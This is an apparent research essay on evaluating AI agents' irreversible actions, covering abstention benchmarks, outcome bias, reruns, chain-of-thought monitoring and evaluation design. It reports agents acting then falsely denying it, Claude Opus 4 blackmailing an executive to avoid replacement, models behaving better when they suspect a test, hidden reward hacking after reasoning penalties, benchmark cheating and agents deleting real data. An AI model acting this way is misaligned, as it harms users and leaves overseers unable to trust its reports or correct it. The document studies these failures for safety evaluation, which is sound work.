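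METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of task length, rather than assuming a constant failure rate. Extending that curve to 99 percent success gives a task length of about half a minute for GPT-5 and, from the February figures, about 9 seconds for Opus 4.6. The constant-rate formula would give Opus 4.6 nearly 13 minutes. The two methods disagree so much that neither should be used to estimate a 99 percent length. METR declines to publish one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could change the result.

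Tasks don't get harder for AI at the same pace as they get longer for people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Within that range, a small change in the required success rate can greatly change the task length at which an AI meets it.

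Which tasks a model fails also matters more than how long it works. METR found that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Dividing a job into shorter steps reduces random slips, but it doesn't help with a step the model can't do.

Measurements of the longest time horizons can depend on how testers score cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Its 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

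Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models are still weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Exceptional decisions often depend on this sort of judgement, with no automatic check for wrong choices.

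### Knowing when not to act

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that complete tasks well also recognise when to stop. For *AGENTABSTAIN*, they built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask a question in the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. One that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act would average at most 25 percent.

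The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent. On average, the models completed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59.1 percent of those they should have stopped. The average score for getting both right was 45.7 percent, compared with about 48 percent if the two abilities were unrelated. Within each model, the correlation between completing a task and holding back on its twin averaged −0.10, so a model's competence at a task did not indicate that it would notice a reason not to do it.

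The agents weren't noticeably more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5 percent of the tasks that called for a change, such as deleting a file, and on 61.8 percent of those that asked only for information. When the warning appeared during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's result. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

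In 17.8 percent of the cases where an agent should have stopped, the failure was harmless because the agent took no critical action, though it didn't say that it was refusing. In 19.7 percent it went ahead. In another 2.6 percent, or 115 cases, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't.

Liu and colleagues ran each task once, and their newest models date from the spring of 2026. Their comparison of model generations suggests that later models could do better or worse. Claude models improved at holding back by 13 percentage points from one generation to the next, and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

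A developer can also train for restraint. In OpenAI's February 2026 system card (safety report) for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the model scored 0.88 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex in training for leaving a simulated user's edits alone. Because OpenAI trained for restraint, the improvement isn't evidence that restraint comes with better coding.

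A model may recognise that an action is wrong and still favour it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged whether to allow or block an action, and in the other it chose what to do next. In some cases the model correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. Altering the model's internal activity to push its judgement towards blocking moved its preference less than 11 percent as much as an alteration aimed at the preference itself.

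The researchers studied mid-sized models and measured their preferences without letting them carry out the actions. The result still gives developers a reason to test what an agent does with a dangerous tool, because its answers to questions about the tool may predict its behavior poorly.

### When the exception is hard to see

An agent can also do badly in an exceptional case because it has no sign that the case is exceptional. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions on named records, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Sometimes two reservations matched the name, and the researchers varied how much the search revealed about the second one.

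| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents: share of runs in which they acted | Newest Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models did much better here. When the search reported a second match, they always opened it and then never acted without asking the user. They acted almost as often when the search gave no sign of a second match as when there was only one record. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better in that situation, because if everything an agent can look up is the same whether there are one or two matching records, it must act equally often in both cases until it asks the user.

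They found the same weakness in τ-bench, whose search for a customer by name and postcode returns only the first match. No two customers in the original benchmark share both, so its scores couldn't have predicted how agents would act when two customers did. When the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode and listed that person first, thirteen earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A search that checked the customer's street before returning an account removed the problem without lowering the rate of completed tasks.

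In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), an agent reads records and then travels back in time to change something. It can't change anything it has already seen to be true, so looking at a record carries a hidden danger. In one story, a dance will succeed only if somebody loaded a golden dragon head onto the troupe's van. The agent can go back and load it, unless it has looked at a photograph that shows the head still in the hall. Looking at the photograph first cuts the chance of success from 100 percent to 30 percent.

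When reading was harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna played almost perfectly. Under the new rule, they read the record they should have avoided in 28, 56 and 39 percent of games, respectively. They had understood the rule, since after reading the record they almost always gave up the change or said that it would fail. DeepSeek Flash read it in only 4 percent of games. Adding a note to every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, reduced the other three models' rates to between 1 and 6 percent.

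The time-travel scenario is artificial, but some real observations also have consequences, such as a laboratory test that uses up the only sample. Near-perfect play under the ordinary rule did not predict that one of these models would make the mistake more than half the time under the other rule. The simple remedy also suggests that the models lacked a reminder more than the ability to reason about the danger.

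### Two deletions in 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw began deleting emails from her inbox, although she had told it to ask before acting. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction when it did.

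At about the same time, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to remove duplicate cloud resources. The agent worked from an old file that described his live system and ran a command that destroyed everything the file listed, including a database of two and a half years of course work and its automatic backups. Amazon recovered the data about a day later.

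Both agents had been useful until circumstances changed in a way they didn't take into account. Yue's inbox was bigger than the one she had tested the agent on, and the file that Grigorev's agent relied on covered far more than the duplicates. We can't estimate from these two cases how often such deletions happen, because nobody counts the times agents tidy an inbox or a server without incident.

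### From small stakes to enormous ones

Developers can't safely give a model real chances to seize power, so they want good habits learned at low stakes to persist when the stakes are enormous. Researchers have tested whether risk aversion persists in this way. A misaligned AI that strongly prefers a modest, likely reward to a small chance of a vast one might accept payment for cooperating instead of attempting to take over.

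*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on choices between gambles with prizes of up to 100 dollars. They then offered it a choice between a likely, moderate reward, labelled as cooperation, and a less likely but astronomically large one, which stood for rebellion. The model chose cooperation about 2 percent of the time before training and about 70 percent after training on worked examples. Two other training methods reached 52 and 39 percent.

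The training clearly carried over to stakes far beyond anything the model had seen. But an AI that chooses rebellion three times in ten is not safe, especially if many copies face the choice. The test was also easier than a real decision. The researchers taught the model an exponential utility function like the one discussed with Samuelson's bet, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. An agent with this function values all prizes above 1,000 dollars almost equally, so it only has to keep giving the same kind of answer as the prize grows. No real resources were at stake, and the model was given exact probabilities for every option, which it wouldn't have in a real opportunity to seize power.

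Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the question instead of the stakes. They placed the decision inside a longer task, made the model act through a tool, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or let the model divide a budget freely. In these new forms, two Qwen models trained directly on gambles made the intended choice only 46 to 57 percent of the time. Without a list of options, models trained this way often put the whole budget into the gamble.

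The alternative was to train models on a written description of a risk-averse character. This produced the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time on the same Qwen models. On two Gemma models it did no better than the older methods, and the larger one became so cautious that it turned down every favourable bet in one test. The training also unintentionally made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. A disposition can thus persist across a huge change in the stakes and still depend on the question's wording, so a test that varies only the stakes may give false confidence.

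### When a model suspects a test

All the experiments described so far used staged cases, and a model that recognises a staged case may behave differently in it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the evaluation about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

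Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gives an example of how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested might affect its conduct. In the scenario, a fictional company planned to replace Claude Opus 4, which found private information it could use to blackmail the executive in charge. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested.

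This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control what the model believed. More careful reasoning in some runs might have led the model both to notice the test and to behave well. Anthropic came closer to testing the cause later that year, when it weakened the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented the idea of being in a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests part of its good conduct depended on that idea.

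If models behave better when they suspect a test, staged tests will make them look safer than they are. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that thinks a bank account is fake may send 5 million dollars that it would never send from a real one. Real emergencies are also unusual enough that a deployed model could mistake one for a test and treat the consequences as imaginary.

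### Evidence that would decide the question

The most direct study would measure the same models on routine work and on staged irreversible decisions, then compare the two rankings. Existing results can't be combined for this purpose because Rabanser et al. and Liu et al. have only four models in common, too few to establish a correlation. Researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and probably more in practice, because models from one company aren't independent.

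Such a study should also compare different kinds of routine evidence. Accuracy might predict little while minor rule-breaking predicts a lot, since an agent that often refunds the wrong amount may also be more likely to delete the wrong account. If minor violations predict grave ones, developers could learn about rare failures from common ones with less effort than forecasting them from near misses. The staged cases would have to be new to the developers, because a model trained on a particular test can score well on it without becoming more careful elsewhere.

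To find out whether results from staged tests hold in real use, developers could publish how many irreversible actions their agents take and how many go wrong, then compare the error rates with earlier test scores. A close match across several models would support using staged cases to predict real conduct, at least for the common kinds of irreversible action. It would be much weaker evidence of how an agent would act if it had an opportunity to seize power, because the record can't safely include such cases.

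## Whether one decision can be judged right or wrong

Somebody has to decide which of the agents' irreversible actions were mistakes before developers can publish how many go wrong. Suppose an agent deletes an old archive and the customer asks for it the next day. The deletion turned out badly, but it may have been the best choice at the time. Another agent may delete an archive without checking anything and happen to do no harm.

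### Good decisions with bad outcomes

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, the average gap was 0.70.

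The man's death doesn't change the odds his physician faced. If survivors live to 70 on average, the operation gives an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 years in pain without it.

Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

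The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. A later experiment ruled this out by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated the choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

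Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 people said that the outcome shouldn't count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96). The average participant thought that the outcome should count, so for many participants the gap may reflect a considered view of what makes a decision good. The study had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell from it whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

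Reviewers who see the results of an agent's actions are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 folders without a simple check, and each deletion has a 1 percent chance of destroying something important. About 990 deletions will look fine. A reviewer who examined the whole series would notice the problem from the roughly ten losses, but one who saw only a single deletion would probably approve it.

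### What the system could have known

A decision is correct if it is the best one available given what the system knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, before it acted. Ignorance doesn't excuse an agent that didn't check if the burden of checking was smaller than the expected harm it would have prevented. This is roughly how Learned Hand defined negligence.

An agent's search may fail to show a second customer with the same name, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Suppose one name in 1,000 has a double, and the agent then picks the wrong person half the time. If a wrong cancellation costs 500 euros, the expected harm is 25 cents, and it may be reasonable not to bother the customer with a question. For a bank transfer of 50,000 euros, the expected harm is 25 euros, so the agent should ask. The agent has the same information in both cases, but acting without asking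 is correct only in the first.

What a language model "knows" is less clear. A model may answer correctly that a mountain road floods after heavy rain, yet ignore this when it sends a rescue team along that road. That decision was wrong because the information was available to the model. If the model never learned about the flooding and had no way to find out, its decision may have been correct, but the developer may have been wrong to let it choose routes.

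The best decision also depends on the system's goals and how cautious the system should be. At Thoma's rescue centre, an evaluator can't call either the certain rescue or the gamble wrong before settling how much caution the centre wants. But sending the team to neither accident would be wrong on any reasonable view.

### One decision, many groups

To judge a decision by its odds, an evaluator has to estimate how likely the bad outcome was. This usually means counting how often similar decisions went wrong, but a decision can resemble others in many ways. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. It isn't clear whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, because the probability depends on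 which group, or reference class, we put the case in.

Suppose an agent can save 10 euros in storage by deleting a folder, but losing the folder would cost 5,000 euros if somebody needed it. Deleting it has a positive expected value only if the chance that somebody needs it is below 0.2 percent. The folder belongs to all four groups in this invented record.

| Past deletions | Number | Somebody needed the folder | Rate | Was deleting right? |
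|---|---|---|---|---|
| All folders | 200,000 | 200 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Folders nobody had opened for a year | 50,000 | 10 | 0.02% | Yes |
| Folders shared by several teams | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | No |
| Shared folders nobody had opened for a year | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | Too few cases to tell |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. But the second and third groups overlap without either containing the other, and the fourth is too small, because one case in 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06 to 13 percent. If we keep adding details, the group will eventually contain only this folder. The group's rate will then be either 0 or 100 percent, so the evaluator will again be judging the decision by its outcome.

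Anyone who chooses the group of decisions used for comparison after a loss can make the same decision look careful or reckless. Evaluators should therefore choose the group beforehand, using only features that the agent could have seen.

Sometimes they don't need to choose a group. The expected harm from deleting the folder is at least 1 euro in every row of the table. If a message to the teams costs 50 cents and would reliably reveal whether they need the folder, the agent should send it, whichever group is right. Deleting the folder without asking was therefore a mistake, even though nobody can say exactly how risky it was.

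### What one failure can show

A bad outcome can still be useful evidence about the policy behind a decision. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a pack. You learn something about the pack from each draw if you don't know how many cards are red, but not if you know the pack is ordinary and you put each card back.

Suppose a policy is either sound, with a failure rate of one in a million, or flawed, with a failure rate of one in a thousand. An evaluator starts by giving a 10 percent chance to "flawed", and the policy then gets its first decision wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the policy is flawed is now:

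(0.1 × 0.001) ÷ (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000001) = 99.1%

If the first decision is right instead, the chance that the policy is flawed falls only from 10 percent to 9.99 percent, because a flawed policy is almost as likely to succeed as a sound one. But a flawed policy is 1,000 times as likely to fail, so after one failure, the policy would have to make about 6,900 correct decisions in a row to bring the chance back down to 10 percent.

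The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance that the policy is flawed after one failure |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Sound policies fail once in 10,000 decisions | 53% |
| The starting chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| The failure follows 10,000 correct decisions | 0.5% |

"Failure" here means a wrong decision. A bad outcome that may be due to luck is much weaker evidence of a poor decision-maker. For example, if a good surgeon loses 8 percent of bypass patients and a poor one loses 16 percent, a single death raises the probability that a surgeon is poor from 10 percent to only 18 percent.

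The last row of the table is misleading because the evaluator considered only two kinds of policy. A third kind might handle all ordinary cases correctly but always fail on one kind of case that comes up once in 10,000 decisions. If the evaluator had given this third kind a starting chance of 1 percent, and kept "flawed" at 10 percent, a failure after 10,000 correct decisions would raise the third kind's chance to about 29 percent. A long clean record followed by one failure is therefore a reason to examine what was unusual about that case.

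### Running the same decision again

A developer can give a model exactly the same input thousands of times, whereas a doctor can't repeat a first meeting with a patient. The developer saves everything the model had read when it made the decision, including its instructions and the results from its tools, and runs the same version of the model from that point. If the model chooses to delete the database in 30 of 1,000 runs, the elicitation probability for that action, meaning how often the model chooses it given that input, is about 3 percent.

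Rerunning an input after a failure can distinguish between policies that fail equally often over a long series. Suppose one policy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every input, while another always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest. If the developer reruns a failed input ten times, the first policy will almost certainly get all ten right, and the second will get all ten wrong.

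The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Requiring two separate runs to agree before an irreversible action would reduce the rate of random failures to one in a trillion, because the runs are independent once the input is fixed. That check would not fix the blind spot, which the developer would have to find and correct.

Developers can also change one detail and rerun the case many times. If an agent deletes the database in 900 of 1,000 runs, but in only 50 of 1,000 after developers remove the user's remark about being in a hurry, the remark probably caused most of the deletions. Nobody can run this test on a human expert, who would remember the first attempt.

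An exact rerun also has an advantage over a staged case because it gives the model the same input as before, with no new signs of a test. Such signs may still appear if the model takes a further step and something is missing.

These frequencies show how often the model takes an action, not whether the action is right. An agent that deletes the folder in every run may be right or wrong every time. Rerunning the model also can't show what would have happened after a different action. If the agent originally sent a supplier a threatening email, the developer can find out how often it would send one but not how the supplier would have answered a polite one. If the agent asks a question that it didn't ask the first time, the record contains no reply, so somebody has to invent one, and the rerun is a staged case from then on.

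The developer also needs to know the case in advance or have a complete record of it. Summer Yue's agent, for example, lost her instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation. If a developer restored the whole conversation, the agent would have the instruction again and might behave perfectly, so the developer would have to restore the condensed version. Other records may lack the contents of a file that somebody has since changed, or depend on a model version that the company has retired. If nobody foresaw the situation, the developer can rerun it only after the harm has happened.

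### Judging a decision by its written reasoning

If an outcome can mislead and a rerun gives only a frequency, an evaluator might look at how the model reached its decision. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only limited thinking in a single step, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, much as people do with a hard maths problem.

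An AI's written reasoning can reveal a bad decision that turned out well. For example, an agent might confuse two folders but still delete the right one, and its reasoning would show the mistake even though nobody lost anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working if developers train models in the wrong way.

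Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an example of such training. In one small run, which wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for "reward hacking" accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes.

According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

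The model was probably cheating more by the end, although anyone judging by its vocabulary would have concluded that it was cheating much less. If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones fell from 888 to about 801. The hacking vocabulary fell much more than the number of openly mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the model mentioned them more briefly or in other words.

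These figures also show how far to trust a chain of thought that mentions no shortcut. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 10 percent of its solutions and never mentions one that it didn't take. At the initial rate of silence, a solution with no mention of a shortcut has a 1.2 percent chance of containing one. At the final rate, the chance is 3.9 percent. An admission is strong evidence of a shortcut in both cases, so written reasoning provides better evidence that a decision was bad than that it was acceptable.

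The penalty probably caused much of the change. In a comparable run, after Google stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But this was an analysis of existing runs, not a planned experiment, and one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

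### Whether the reasoning will stay informative

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. The researchers hadn't trained either model to hide the hints, though both models are now old.

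In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. A model that can't control its reasoning when asked would presumably have trouble disguising it from a monitor. However, Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

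By November, OpenAI's researchers were less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can control their reasoning and how much they can do without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Models that predict text better before further training can do more without written reasoning, as can models with some changes in architecture. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

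OpenAI's Astra model may already use one such change. Press reports in September 2026 said that it uses "recurrent depth", meaning it passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports that some experts see this as a dangerous step towards reasoning that people can't read. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

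How much a model can do without writing down its reasoning matters a great deal for single irreversible decisions. A model may be unable to work out a complicated plan to evade a monitor without notes, but it can decide to delete a folder without them. Relying on models' need to write down their reasoning therefore gives the least protection against simple, destructive mistakes.

Training might also improve the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method uses no monitor, so the model has none to fool. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one trained against a monitor. But text can perfectly predict an action without explaining it. For example, an agent might delete folders in half of all cases and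 always write "I will delete this" beforehand, without giving a reason.

### What would settle how far to rely on it

Researchers could test an agent's written reasoning by planting a known cause and running the same decision many times. Suppose the agent deletes a folder in 2 percent of runs without the planted cause, and in 40 percent of runs when a message in its inbox offers a bonus for freeing up storage. The message then accounts for about 38 of every 40 deletions, or 95 percent. If the agent mentions the message in only 60 percent of those deletions, it left out a cause in at least 35 percent of them. Repeating the test with many kinds of cause, and with actions of different severity, would show when readers can trust the written reasoning.

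Researchers could also edit the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. If an agent writes that a folder has a backup and then deletes the folder, they can change the sentence to say that there is no backup. If the agent still deletes the folder just as often, it wasn't relying on the backup.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants all the leading companies to publish how long a task their models can complete without written reasoning, alongside how well their base models predict text, as OpenAI has done. If a model can handle a decision silently, evaluators should treat its written reasons as claims to check. To measure the effect of training, developers could take several copies of one model, penalise the reasoning of half of them, chosen at random, and compare how often each copy takes a shortcut without mentioning it.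 With several copies in each half, they could tell whether a rise like the one from 11.2 to 36.4 percent was larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

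## Designing an evaluation when some actions cannot be undone

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle a million customer requests a year. In about 1,000 of them, the agent has to do something irreversible, such as permanently deleting a customer's records or sending a payment that no bank will return. The shop can accept at most one wrong irreversible action a year. To test the agent against that limit, the shop's evaluators first need a list of every action it can take.

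### Listing and classing the actions

A list of tools isn't detailed enough, because the same database tool may look up an address or delete every customer record, depending on the command. Evaluators should therefore classify each kind of command the agent can give a tool, rather than the tool as a whole. Waghmare and Sufi designed their R0–R4 scale to work this way. Their software starts from the tool's broadest effect and lowers the class only for commands that a written rule identifies as safer. It treats unrecognised actions as irreversible.

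They also suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each class. The last column below shows how an evaluator who favours the mixed standard could judge the agent's decisions.

| Class | Suggested freedom | Possible standard |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no external effect | Act | Average accuracy |
| R1: restorable | Act, then tell the user | Average accuracy, if tests show that restoring works |
| R2: compensable at a bounded cost | Ask, or act within a budget agreed in advance | Average cost, including compensation |
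| R3: hard to repair | Ask every time | A limit on wrong actions per year |
| R4: irreversible | Never act without explicit authorisation | A limit on wrong actions per year, separate for each level of severity |

Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools from 20 software packages that connect agents to other programs. They labeled 333 tools R0 (changes nothing) and 115 R4 (irreversible), so more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible in their broadest use. Many tools also come with developers' hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints to the same scale and found that they differed from the draft labels for 118 of 481 tools. An agent following the hints would have acted without the approval required by the labels for 20 tools, and would have asked for unrequired approval for 41. Either the hint or the label could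 be wrong, so evaluators should check each disagreement.

An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, sending a message is riskier after the agent has read private data. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, some of which contained instructions planted by attackers. A rule requiring approval before any change would have caught 18 of 29 harmful actions. A rule that also tracked whether the agent had read data would have caught all 29 and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 instead of 1,895). All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

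### Checking that an undo works

The shop should put an action in R1 only if recovery works in the agent's actual surroundings. In their draft labels, Waghmare and Sufi put saving changes in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, in R1 because a standard command reverses it. When they saved changes during an unfinished merge of two versions, the command restored the files but not Git's record of the merge. They also closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. In their tests, text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

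Evaluators should also test recovery after someone else has made changes, since restoring an old copy can erase later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, a method that merged both sets of changes preserved a colleague's edits to a different paragraph. When both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The shop could let its agent edit a copy of the customer database, add some new orders, and then try to undo the agent's edit without losing the orders. If that fails, the edit belongs in a stricter class.

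### Estimating how often irreversible actions occur

Anthropic's figure of 0.8 percent is a useful starting point, but it counts single actions rather than tasks. If each task takes 20 actions, the share of tasks with an irreversible action could be anywhere from 0.8 percent, if those actions are concentrated in tasks that contain nothing else, to 16 percent, if no task has more than one. Anthropic couldn't narrow this range because it has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, and some may have been simulations. The shop therefore needs to measure its own traffic.

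A language model can search the shop's logs for irreversible steps, but when such steps are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false-alarm rate is low. If the model wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other tasks, it will add about 5,000 false alarms to the 1,000 real cases. People can remove these by checking the flagged tasks. To find cases the model missed, they also have to check some unflagged tasks, starting with those that used a tool capable of irreversible actions.

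If evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and find ten with an irreversible step, the true number of such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 480 to 1,840 a year. The shop should plan for the higher figure unless it can have more tasks read. The rest of this example assumes the true number is 1,000 a year.

### Setting the limit

One wrong action in 1,000 irreversible tasks is a failure rate of 0.1 percent. But "at most one a year" could mean an average or a limit for each year. At that failure rate, an agent doing 1,000 such tasks a year averages one mistake a year but has a 26 percent chance of making two or more in a given year. To be 95 percent sure of no more than one in a given year, the shop would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2,800. The calculations below use the easier target, an average of one a year.

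The most serious actions may need their own limit. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 irreversible tasks are deletions and the rest are payments. In a test of 3,000 cases that matches real use, only 150 will be deletions. A perfect record on those 150 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 2 percent, or one wrong deletion a year. If the shop can accept only one wrong deletion in ten years, it needs to test about 1,500 deletion cases.

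### Building the staged cases

Most staged cases should start from real tasks. Evaluators can replay a recorded request up to the irreversible step, then let the agent continue in a copy of the system, where payments and deletions have no outside effect. Requests written for a test can differ greatly from real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The test requests may be closer to what real attackers write, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

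Each test case should be paired with another that differs in one detail and calls for a different response. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) includes 48 such pairs among 156 short scenarios. In one scenario, the agent can move a file to the bin, where the user can restore it for 30 days. In the paired scenario, the agent can delete the file permanently. Across ten models, making an action irreversible reduced how often the model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. These figures are rough because some pairs also changed something else.

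Testing a policy on pairs of scenarios can show that it only looks careful. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that chose a response by searching for certain words. Its choices matched human judgements more often than those of eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

The evaluation should also have the agent carry out the task, since it may be more cautious when judging a proposed action than when acting. Every model Pochampally tested asked the user less often when it had to act with tools than when it judged an action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the share of cases in which it asked fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

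Errors in the test are a serious problem when failures are this rare. Three annotators rated a sample of the paired tasks in AGENTABSTAIN, and each judged 2 to 6 percent of them badly designed. At that rate, 3,000 staged cases would include 60 to 180 bad ones, while an agent at the shop's limit would fail only about three. People should therefore review every apparent failure, and also a sample of the successes, because a wrong label can hide a failure. Clear rules help with labelling and conduct. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit written policy, they chose correctly in 97 to 100 percent of cases.

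### Scoring questions and refusals

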